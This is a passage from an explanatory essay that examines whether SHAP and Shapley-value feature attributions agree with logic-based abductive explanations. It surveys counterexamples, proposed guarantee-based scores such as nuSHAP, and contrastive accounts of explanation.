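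### How far the counts carry over

All these scores rest on the assumption that every combination of feature values is equally likely. For the meningitis tree, this means half of all patients are in a coma and half have petechiae. The scores depend on these frequencies, so the number of inversions does too.

The effect is easy to calculate for the first patient's petechiae. Suppose that a share p of patients have them, and that the features remain independent and otherwise keep their frequencies. For any coalition S, let g be the average output over patients without petechiae who match this patient on the features in S. Before petechiae join S, the average output is p × 1 + (1 − p) × g, because everyone with petechiae gets a 1. Afterwards it is g. The marginal contribution is therefore

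g − (p + (1 − p)g) = −p(1 − g)

The score for petechiae is proportional to p, the share of patients who have them, because every marginal contribution is. If 10% of patients had petechiae instead of 50%, the score would shrink from −0.1428 to about −0.03. That is smaller in absolute value than the 0.0449 for vomiting and zone, although those two scores would also change. This inversion may therefore exist only because the calculation uses such a high frequency for petechiae. For other patients or other models, realistic frequencies could just as well create inversions that don't appear under the uniform distribution.

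The smallest of the five datasets describes patients after surgery. Its eight features allow 4,860 combinations of values, but Huang and Marques-Silva built the decision diagram from 66 cases, so nearly all the inputs that enter the averages do not appear in the data. This model also has the highest share of inversions among the five, 22 of 66.

A different value function would change the counts again. Huang and Marques-Silva report that disagreements for Boolean classifiers were far more frequent in their first experiments with baselines than in the original enumeration, but they give no figures.

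Counts based on exact scores also don't describe what users of the SHAP software see. Huang and Marques-Silva ran SHAP on uniformly sampled inputs for the six models in their first paper. It ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs (3.5%). For about 70% of the inputs, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. Estimation errors this large could hide an inversion in the exact scores or create one that isn't there.

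Few measurements exist for larger models. *The Explanation Game* and the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues report experiments on models with up to 180 features and on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, but they compare SHAP's rankings with those of an alternative score and do not count inversions.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, come closer to measuring how often the scores and the logic disagree. They trained networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses to recognise handwritten digits, then used the tool SHAP to score the pixels. They took SHAP to treat a pixel as relevant if the absolute value of its score exceeded a threshold. On average, 47% of these pixels could not affect the output, because all their connections to the rest of the network had zero weight. The share fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37%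 with a million, which took 37 times as much computing time.

This failure probably comes from estimation error in the tool, not from the score itself. An exact interventional score is zero for any input that the model doesn't use, and the tool's results improved with more samples. Kar and colleagues therefore provide evidence against trusting the software on large inputs, but little evidence about how often exact scores would disagree with the logic there.

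Huang and Marques-Silva think it is unrealistic to compute exact scores for the complex classifiers used in many applications. They also consider evidence from such scores irrelevant, because they believe a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. They instead call for future work to identify families of classifiers for which Shapley values are provably not misleading.

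## Is a logical guarantee a fair standard for judging an average?

The counterexamples prove that SHAP scores do not track relevance. Whether this makes the scores misleading depends on whether they ought to track it. Létoffé and colleagues assume they should, because they call scores misleading unless the features that score zero are exactly the irrelevant ones. That assumption is reasonable for a reader who wants to know which features help guarantee a particular prediction. It is harder to defend as a test of the average, which measures something else.

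No published paper seems to be devoted to defending SHAP scores against the counterexamples. The fullest list of objections to the counterexamples comes from critics of SHAP scores, Huang and Marques-Silva, who answer several in their September 2023 report and note that some began as comments on their earlier papers. Most of these objections can be put more strongly than they are in the report.

### Two questions with different answers

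An abductive explanation identifies what guarantees an output, while a SHAP score measures how far a feature moves the expected output on average. In the two-feature regression tree, feature 1 guarantees the output, and its effects on the expected output cancel out. Both statements are true, so the guarantee doesn't show that the SHAP score is wrong.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning that kept them from misleading people in such cases. By definition, though, each score does have a meaning, which is the average change in the expected output. The two have a stronger case when they question the use of that average. They point out that the case for Shapley values rests purely on axioms, and that nobody has proved that the values capture any property connected with explanation. The axioms describe a fair way to divide a total, and a doctor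 checking a diagnosis may have no total to divide. Defenders therefore need to go beyond the definition and name a task for which the average is the right quantity.

### Features that matter only at other inputs

A feature can be irrelevant for one input and still affect the output at many others. An example in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) shows why an average might reflect this. A classifier has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if at least one is 1, like four smoke detectors wired to one alarm. If only detector 4 detects smoke, it is the only relevant feature, and Marques-Silva calls the other three "absolutely unimportant".

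With all 16 inputs equally likely, detector 4 scores 15/64 and each of the others scores −11/192. The alarm sounds for 15 of the 16 inputs, but for only 7 of the 8 in which detector 1 is silent. Learning that detector 1 is silent therefore makes an alarm slightly less likely, which is why its score is negative. By the critics' definition these scores are misleading, even though detector 4, the relevant feature, has by far the largest score.

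The critics' main argument for giving an irrelevant feature a score of zero is that one never needs to fix it to keep the prediction or alter it to change the prediction. That is true, but the feature's value can still affect whether changes to other features change the prediction. In the critics' own four-feature example, the output is 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0, and x₄ is irrelevant but has the largest score. Setting any one of the first three features to 0 changes the output to 1, but if x₄ were 0, no change to those three would have any effect.

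Huang and Marques-Silva warn that the positive score of x₄ could lead a reader to think that this feature would help change the prediction from 0 to 1. Changing x₄ would not help, but the output can be 1 only if x₄ stays at 1. Learning that x₄ = 1 doubles the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8, and the score reflects that. The score still does little to explain why the output is 0, since the largest score belongs to a feature value that favours a 1.

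### One input can break a guarantee

A logical guarantee has to hold for every possible input, so a single combination of values that never occurs in practice can make an otherwise irrelevant feature relevant. An average can give such combinations little or no weight, depending on the reference distribution.

The two measures treat rare inputs differently in the two-feature tree. Suppose x₁ = 0 in a share ε of inputs, while x₂ is still 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of x₁. Feature 1 then scores 0 and feature 2 scores ε/2. If ε is 1%, the average output is 0.995 and feature 2 scores only 0.005, because this prediction is close to the average. Feature 1 remains the only relevant feature however small ε is, as long as inputs with x₁ = 0 are possible. Rarity makes the critics' complaint less important here but doesn't remove it, because the feature that guarantees the output scores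 zero for every ε.

Sometimes it is right to ignore how often an input occurs. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes a model fail, and an engineer who certifies a safety-critical system has to consider that input too. A doctor who wants to know what set one patient apart from typical patients has less reason to consider it.

The critics also have a version of their explanations that avoids impossible inputs. Létoffé and colleagues let the guarantee range only over a sample, such as the training data. A set of features is then sufficient if every sampled input that matches on those features has the same output. Marques-Silva illustrates this with seven sampled inputs. The one to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), in class 1, and four of the others are in class 0:

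| Sampled input in class 0 | Features that differ from (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

The formal contrastive explanations are the smallest sets in the right-hand column, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. By the duality, the abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 4}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But {2, 4} is sufficient only because no other input in the sample has a 1 for both features. If the sample also contained (0, 1, 0, 1), in class 0, {1, 3} would be a third formal contrastive explanation. The abductive explanations would become {1} and {2, 3, 4}, and feature 3 would be relevant.

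Sampling removes the impossible inputs, but one additional sampled case can change which features are relevant. SHAP scores also depend on the choice of reference distribution, so both approaches require a choice of which inputs to compare with.

### A yes-or-no standard

Relevance has no degrees, so a feature that occurs in one abductive explanation out of a hundred is as relevant as one that occurs in ninety. The critics single out necessary features, which occur in every abductive explanation, but they don't grade features that occur in only some.

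For regression models, relevance also depends on the threshold δ. In the two-feature tree, feature 2 is irrelevant only if δ is below 1/2. From 1/2 up to 3/2, holding x₂ at 1 is enough to keep the output within the threshold, so both features are relevant. Létoffé and colleagues note that research on adversarial robustness already uses such thresholds. Another advantage of a threshold is that whoever sets it has to decide explicitly how large a change matters. But a score that doesn't use δ can hardly be zero for exactly the irrelevant features at every δ.

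The definition also depends on what counts as a smallest explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva defend their definition by its origin in logic-based abduction, but that field has several definitions of a smallest explanation. They require only that no feature can be dropped, while a stricter rule would accept only the explanations with the fewest features. They prove that the stricter rule never makes an irrelevant feature relevant, and they argue that it would leave their conclusions intact because most of their examples have a single explanation.

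The stricter rule can, however, make a relevant feature irrelevant. For the two meningitis patients whose zone scored exactly zero, petechiae alone guaranteed the diagnosis, and every other abductive explanation had at least two features. If only the explanation with the fewest features counts, petechiae are the only relevant feature, and the zero for zone is correct. Petechiae also have the largest score, so neither patient has an inversion under this rule. The scores would still count as misleading, because age would be irrelevant but have a score of 0.1172. The two-feature tree is unaffected because it has only one explanation, but the number of inversions in the meningitis tree depends on which rule the critics choose.

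### What the origin of relevance can support

Some researchers dispute that abductive explanations are a case of logic-based abduction. Létoffé and colleagues respond by writing the model as a logical theory and treating "this feature has its actual value" as a hypothesis for each feature. The observation to explain is the model's output. An abductive explanation is then a smallest set of hypotheses that, together with the theory, implies the observation. Logic-based abduction also requires the hypotheses to be consistent with the theory, which they always are here because the actual input satisfies all of them.

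The construction works, but this case is unusual. Abduction normally means inferring something unknown from an observation, as when a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. Here every hypothesis is already known to be true, and the only question is which ones to mention. The link to abduction shows that relevance is a precise concept with a history outside this dispute, but not that a number assigned to a feature must be zero whenever the feature is irrelevant.

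The critics' appeal to adversarial examples is similarly limited. The term usually refers to small changes that ought not to affect the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva don't restrict the size of the change, so their theorem covers any input with a different output. If moving a patient from one age group to the other changed the diagnosis, that would count as an adversarial example, although a doctor might expect the diagnosis to change. The theorem also follows from the definition of relevance, so it gives no separate reason to judge an average by relevance.

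### What Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised

The critics have a stronger argument if SHAP's advocates promised that the scores would track relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva cite the 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which introduced the value function that Lundberg and Lee later built on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko promise a contribution of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction", and in another passage they promise that the contributions will reflect "any effect the features might have" on the output. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the paper never formally defines influence or effect, and they rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

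The two promises are different, and "influence" has at least three possible meanings. The table shows which combinations hold for exact SHAP scores:

| A feature has influence if … | No influence means a score of zero | Influence means a nonzero score |
|---|---|---|
| it is relevant for this input | False | False |
| changing it alters the output for some input | True if the features are independent | False |
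| it changes the value of some coalition | True | False |

The two-feature tree alone shows that every "False" in the table is correct. Feature 2 is irrelevant for (1, 1) but scores 1/4. Feature 1 has influence in all three senses but scores 0.

The promise of a zero is therefore defensible if influence means changing the value of some coalition, because it is then simply the dummy axiom. But the wording supports the critics' reading, since "the prediction" suggests the case at hand and not the model's behaviour elsewhere. The same paper also promises equal contributions to feature values with identical influence. In the earlier model that requires both a steady job and a clean record, the two features play the same logical role for an applicant who has both, but the steady job scores 0.15 and the clean record 0.45 because a clean record is rarer. This promise also holds only if influence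 means an effect on the values of coalitions, and few readers would guess that meaning.

The claim that the scores reflect every effect fails on all three readings. It would be true if "reflect" meant only that every effect enters the average, where it may cancel against others, but a reader who sees a score of zero cannot tell whether anything has cancelled. On this point the critics have refuted a published claim about Shapley values without using relevance as a standard.

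### How much a counterexample can refute

The critics' principle that one counterexample refutes a theory holds for general claims, such as the claim that every effect shows up in the scores. The formula for the scores is a definition, so a counterexample can only refute claims about what it is good for.

The critics also point to the inversions in published decision trees, which show that Shapley values disagree with relevance in practice as well as in constructed examples. But this evidence can't establish that relevance is the right standard, because the critics use relevance to decide what counts as an inversion.

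One of the critics' examples makes a case against SHAP scores without this standard. Marques-Silva takes the three-feature classifier with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7 and renames the last two classes 2 and 3. For the input (1, 1, 2), the scores change as follows:

| | Classes 4 and 7 | Classes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Feature 2 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.222 |

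Renaming the classes moves feature 1 from last place to first when features are ranked by absolute value. This rules out averaging class labels, but not using SHAP scores for probabilities, prices and other outputs whose size is meaningful.

Supporters of SHAP also point to its success. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, which acknowledges that some studies have found limitations but defends the tool by its "demonstrated effectiveness" and by the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in publications that rely on the tool. They are right about popularity, but their counterexamples justify reassessing a study only if it took a score to show that a feature did or did not determine a prediction,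 or that it had no effect at all. The counterexamples give no reason to correct a study that used exact scores to describe changes in the expected output.

In 2023 the critics announced a refutation of Shapley values for explainability, but they have since narrowed their claim. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) places the fault in the value function instead, and Marques-Silva said in a 2026 talk that the theory of Shapley values is not incorrect. The critics now treat agreement with relevance as a requirement that a better value function should meet. As a requirement, it no longer has to follow from what the average was meant to measure, and users can accept or reject it depending on what they want to know.

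## Can Shapley values be rebuilt on logical explanations?

Shapley's formula accepts any value function, so the critics could keep the formula and replace only the average inside it. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues propose a value function that records whether a coalition guarantees the prediction:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For the two-feature regression tree and the input (1, 1), the old and new coalition values are these:

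| Coalition | Expected output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 5/4 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 raises the new value from 0 to 1 whether it joins first or second, so its score is 1. Feature 2 never changes the value, so its score is 0. The SHAP scores were 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

This result requires a threshold δ below 1/2. From 1/2 up to 3/2, either feature alone is sufficient, so both score 1/2. (Létoffé and colleagues set δ to exactly 0.5 for this tree, but their list of explanations requires a lower threshold.)

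### A feature's share of the guarantees

Adding a feature to a coalition never removes a guarantee, so unless the model gives every input the same prediction, the value rises from 0 to 1 exactly once as the features join. The feature that joins at that point is pivotal, and a feature's score is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. No score is negative, and the scores add up to 1.

A feature gets a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. When a feature is pivotal, the coalition it completes contains an abductive explanation, which must include the feature because the coalition does not guarantee the prediction without it. Conversely, a relevant feature is pivotal in any order that starts with the other members of one of its abductive explanations, followed by the feature itself.

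The numbering of classes no longer affects the scores, because the value function depends only on whether two predictions are the same. For the three-feature classifier with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, the features now score 1, 0 and 0 on the input (1, 1, 2), and renaming classes 4 and 7 leaves these scores unchanged.

Political scientists have measured power in this way since 1954, when Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the formula to committees, where a coalition of voters either wins or loses. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a bill needs 51 votes. The largest party needs one of the other two, and they cannot win without it. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the largest party turns a losing coalition into a winning one in two thirds of the possible orders, and each of the others does so in one sixth. By this measure, the party with one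 seat has as much power as the party with 49.

The three-feature switch has the same structure. Its abductive explanations for (1, 1, 1) are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so feature 2 corresponds to the largest party. The scores change from 1/8, 3/8 and 0 to 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so feature 3, which is relevant, no longer scores zero.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a less drastic fix that still uses an average. Its value function is the share of inputs matching x on the coalition that also have the same prediction as x. On six small decision trees, the SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified tool never did. But when a Boolean classifier outputs 1 for x, this share equals the expected output, so the switch's third feature would still score zero.

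### Scores that count explanations

Other researchers skip the coalitions and count abductive explanations directly. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a bank that approves a loan on any of three grounds. The applicant is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {balance}. Reporting only one would hide the others, so the paper turns the whole list into one number per feature. It offers three ways to do so:

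- The Holler–Packel index is the number of abductive explanations that contain the feature.
- The Deegan–Packel index is the same count, except that an explanation with k features counts as 1/k.
- The responsibility index is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature. It takes its name from a measure of causation.

The table compares them with the two Shapley scores. For the SHAP scores, we assume that half of all applicants meet each of the four conditions, independently of the others.

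| | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Balance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Guarantee-based Shapley | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1 |
| SHAP | 5/192 | 5/192 | 13/192 | 13/192 | 3/16 |

The credit score is pivotal in 5/12 of the orders. It joins first in a quarter of them, and second, after age or purpose, in another sixth. All the importance scores except Holler–Packel rank credit score and balance above age and purpose, and SHAP agrees with the logical explanations in this example.

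All three indices give zero to irrelevant features and ignore the order in which the features are listed. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel also share a monotonicity axiom, under which a feature's score must not fall if the feature keeps all its abductive explanations and perhaps gains some. Deegan–Packel scores must add up to the number of abductive explanations, while Holler–Packel scores must add up to the sum of the features' counts. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies its axioms. Uniqueness is a weak argument for Holler–Packel, since its last axiom simply prescribes the sum that the index produces.

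The responsibility index has different axioms. A feature's score must not fall when its smallest explanation gets smaller, and a feature whose only explanation is itself must score 1. Merging several relevant features into one must not produce a score above the sum of their separate scores.

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no index whose scores always add up to 1 can satisfy both the monotonicity axiom and the two shared conditions. If a model returns x₁, then {1} is the only abductive explanation for (1, 1), and feature 1 must score 1. If a model instead returns 1 when x₁ or x₂ is 1, then {1} and {2} are the explanations, and each feature must score 1/2. But feature 1 has the same explanation in both models, so monotonicity requires it to have the same score in both.

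The guarantee-based Shapley scores add up to 1, so they have to break the axiom. As a result, a score of 1/2 can mean two different things. In the model with the steady job and the clean record, an applicant needs both to guarantee approval, while lacking either one guarantees refusal. Yet an applicant with both and an applicant with neither get the same scores, 1/2 for each feature. The Deegan–Packel index gives each feature 1/2 for the first applicant and 1 for the second.

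The indices can also give counterintuitive rankings. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) consider a prediction with the abductive explanations {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Holler–Packel ranks features 2 to 5 above feature 1, although feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction. In their second case, one explanation is {1, 8}, and ten others each consist of feature 2 and two more features. The responsibility index ranks feature 1 above feature 2, which they call unsatisfactory. The guarantee-based Shapley scores match the critics' intuition in both cases. Feature 1 scores 0.81 and feature 2 scores 0.04 in the first case, while feature 1 scores 0.19 and feature 2 scores 0.36 in the second. But these are intuitions about importance, and someone who values short explanations could defend the responsibility index.

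Jinqiang Yu and colleagues independently developed two of these indices in 2023. Biradar and colleagues note that Yu's "formal feature attribution" corresponds to the Holler–Packel index, and its weighted form to the Deegan–Packel index. Yu and colleagues focused on computing the scores and gave no axioms for them.

Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on classifiers designed to deceive SHAP. These classifiers use only race for inputs that look like real defendants, and two meaningless features for all other inputs. SHAP evaluates many unrealistic inputs, so it gives the meaningless features part of the credit. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, SHAP ranked race first in 42% of test cases, while the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices did so in 87% and the responsibility index in 95%. The 95% is less impressive than it looks because the responsibility index produces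 many ties. It also ranked each of the meaningless features first in about 61% of cases.

### Credit for coalitions that fall short

The guarantee-based value function gives every insufficient coalition a zero, even one that rules out almost every change to the prediction. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) give such coalitions partial credit in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. For each formal contrastive explanation, they count the inputs that differ from x in exactly the features in that explanation and get a different prediction. Fixing any one of those features at its value in x rules out all of these inputs. A coalition's value is the total number of counted inputs it rules out, divided by the number of formal contrastive explanations.

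With this value function, Shapley's formula splits each count equally among the features in the explanation. In the paper's example, the formal contrastive explanations are {1, 2} with one such input, {1, 3} with four and {2, 3} with two. The scores are:

- feature 1: (1/2 + 4/2) / 3 = 5/6
- feature 2: (1/2 + 2/2) / 3 = 1/2
- feature 3: (4/2 + 2/2) / 3 = 1

The abductive explanations are the same three pairs, so the guarantee-based scores would be 1/3 for every feature. The paper's second score uses the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, which gives all coalitions equal weight. Each feature in a k-feature explanation then gets 1/2^(k−1) of the count instead of 1/k, which makes no difference for pairs.

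A drawback of the finer ranking is that splitting one value of feature 3 into two categories would change the counts, and therefore the scores, even if the model treated both categories alike.

### nuSHAP

*The Explanation Game* introduces nuSHAP, a program that estimates the guarantee-based Shapley scores. It samples random orders of the features and scores each feature by the share of orders in which it is pivotal. The number of orders depends on the accuracy the user wants. The experiments aimed for an error of at most 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. An irrelevant feature always gets exactly zero because it is never pivotal. A relevant feature that is rarely pivotal can also get zero if it isn't pivotal in any of the sampled orders.

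Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs can take too long for a complex model, and nuSHAP needs many checks. It uses the sample-based version of the guarantee instead, which covers only the inputs in a given sample. One check then takes time at most proportional to the number of features times the number of sampled inputs.

The error bound covers only the random choice of orders. It doesn't account for inputs missing from the sample, any of which could break a guarantee. If no other sampled input shares any of x's values, each feature alone counts as sufficient, so all features get equal scores. Conditional SHAP scores are also equal on such data.

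### The comparison with SHAP

The same paper compares how nuSHAP and SHAP rank features on eleven datasets, using 50 test cases from each except MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it uses 20. To make the comparison fair, nuSHAP used the inputs that SHAP had generated. Agreement is measured by rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of features that the two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on to the top five, and weights these shares by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.

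The table ranks SHAP's scores by absolute value. The chance column shows the average overlap of two random rankings, and the times are average seconds per case.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Chance | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
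| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
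| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The mean overlap is above chance on every dataset except MNIST, and on iris it is close to the maximum. The summary of these results in Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview, "essentially no correlation", is therefore true only of MNIST. Even identical rankings would have an overlap of only 0.97, the sum of the five weights, or 0.94 for the four features of iris. This is why the overlap never reaches 1, which the original paper describes as surprising.

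Low overlap values can also exaggerate the disagreement. Swapping just the first two features lowers the overlap from 0.97 to 0.47, so rankings that largely agree could still produce the mean of 0.50 on corral. Guarantee-based scores often tie, as they did for the loan applicant, and ranking the features requires breaking the ties somehow.

However, estimation error can explain little of the disagreement for corral and mux6. The sample contained nearly all 64 possible inputs, and SHAP went through the coalitions instead of sampling them. The difference there must therefore come mainly from the two value functions.

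*The Explanation Game* concludes that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all tests, but this conclusion assumes that nuSHAP's rankings are correct. The two programs estimate different quantities, so their rankings could differ even if neither made an error. On a dataset about reoffending, Huang and colleagues found that two logical scores, their own partial-credit scores and Yu's weighted attribution, often put different features at the top. A mismatch with one logical ranking therefore doesn't show that a score is wrong.

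nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets. It had an advantage, though, because SHAP had already generated the inputs it used.

### What the new scores leave out

Guarantee-based scores have no sign to show whether a feature counted for or against a prediction. The prediction for the meningitis patient without petechiae had the abductive explanations {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}, so age now scores 2/3, zone and vomiting score 1/6 each, and petechiae score 0. This removes the inversion, but the scores no longer show that the absence of petechiae counted against the diagnosis.

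Scores based on logical explanations also do not show the size of an effect. For the refused applicant's credit score of 510, the SHAP scores were −30 for income, −60 for missed payments and 0 for years at the address. If any change in the credit score counts as a different prediction, all three features must be fixed to guarantee 510, so each gets a logic-based score of 1/3. These scores always add up to 1, so they cannot account for the 90-point difference between this applicant's credit score and the average. A larger δ, which would count nearby credit scores as the same prediction, could give the features different scores, but the user would have to choose it.

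Exact computation also becomes harder. For some restricted types of logical circuit, algorithms can compute exact SHAP scores in time polynomial in the circuit's size. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the guarantee-based scores for the same circuits is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

Scores computed from a list of explanations can also be slow to compute, because the list can grow exponentially with the number of features. Huang and colleagues computed their partial-credit scores for single decision trees in a small fraction of a second. But for boosted trees trained to recognise vehicles, both their scores and Yu's weighted attribution took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP.

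## Do Shapley values say why this outcome occurred rather than another?

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her. Philosophers call this a contrastive question, and they call the outcome that occurred the fact and the one that didn't the foil. Shapley values also involve a contrast, because they divide up the difference between a prediction and a reference value. But the reference value is usually an average, which is rarely the foil people have in mind.

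### Facts and foils

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation. One of its four main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't state the alternative, called the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too.

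The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed in 1990 that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this with a program that identifies small animals in images. In his example, spiders have eight legs, while beetles and flies both have six, and beetles have two eyes, while flies have five. The number of legs explains why the program answered "beetle" rather than "spider", but not why it answered "beetle" rather than "fly".

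People also select among causes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a driver who died in an accident, then asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants who read that he had taken an unusual route tended to imagine a different route, and those who read that he had left early tended to imagine a different departure time. In 1986, Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed more generally that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind.

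Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Miller cites Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who think people often ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, but ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. A refusal that surprises the applicant would prompt a contrastive question.

### The average as a foil

Kumar and colleagues read SHAP scores as explaining why the model gave this output rather than the average one. They object that there may be no possible case with the average output, in which case nobody who understands the situation would have expected it.

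They also doubt that averaging over all possible contrasts summarises them sensibly, since people care about some contrasts more than others. The average can hide the fact that two features play equal parts in the individual comparisons, as it does in the model that requires a steady job and a clean record. When an applicant who meets both conditions is compared with someone who lacks only a job, the job gets the full score of 1. Compared with someone who lacks only a clean record, the record gets 1, and compared with someone who lacks both, each gets 1/2. The record's SHAP score is three times the job's only because 40% of applicants lack just a clean record and 10% lack just a job.

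Kumar and colleagues support their objection with an example that Miller took from Lipton. Some beetles grow unusually long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. Lipton would cite the temperature to explain why such a beetle has longer wings than another, because the temperature is necessary for long wings. Neither mutation is necessary, since the other could take its place. He would prefer the temperature even if he knew which mutation the beetle had. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with splitting the credit among all three factors.

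The conflict depends on which beetles are compared. Suppose a model returns 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and the reference is a beetle with neither mutation, kept at another temperature. If the long-winged beetle has both mutations, the temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the Shapley values also favour the temperature. If it has only one mutation, that mutation and the temperature score 1/2 each, and the values no longer match Lipton's preference. But if the reference beetle has the same mutation and differs only in temperature, the temperature gets all the credit, and if it lives at the same temperature but lacks the mutation, the mutation gets all the credit. The example is therefore a stronger argument against leaving the foil unspecified than against Shapley's formula.

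### Choosing the reference to fit the question

Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019, not the 2025 paper that introduced nuSHAP) proposes specifying the foil, the alternative outcome to compare against. The user first asks a contrastive question and picks reference inputs that represent its foil. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+ rather than an A−, the user would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. The method then computes Shapley values against each reference separately, and the user checks how they vary before relying on their mean.

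Shapley values answer a slightly different question from the one the applicant asked. She asked why she was refused rather than approved, which contrasts two outcomes for one person. Shapley values explain why she was refused while certain other people were approved. Van Bouwel and Weber treat these as different types of contrast. Explaining the difference between her and those people answers her question only to the extent that they are a fair comparison.

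Merrick and Taly tested the method on three models, one of which predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. When they used all the data as references, the hour of day had a mean score of only 3, while temperature had a mean score of 47. But when the prediction was compared with each reference separately, the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature for more than 60% of the references. Its mean was small because its positive and negative scores cancelled out.

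Another model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave a low prediction to someone with a high level of education. Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the scores they produced:

| References | Share | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
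| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 |

Education seems not to matter on average, but it counts in this person's favour when they are compared with group 4 and heavily against them when they are compared with group 5. More than half of the references had predictions about as low as this person's, so comparing this person with them explains almost nothing.

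The third model estimated the risk that a borrower would default, and it rejected an applicant with a high income. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each had an attribution of 0.00. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applicants, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, together nearly a third of the difference to be explained. Changing the comparison group did not change the main reason, the number of recently opened accounts, which had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

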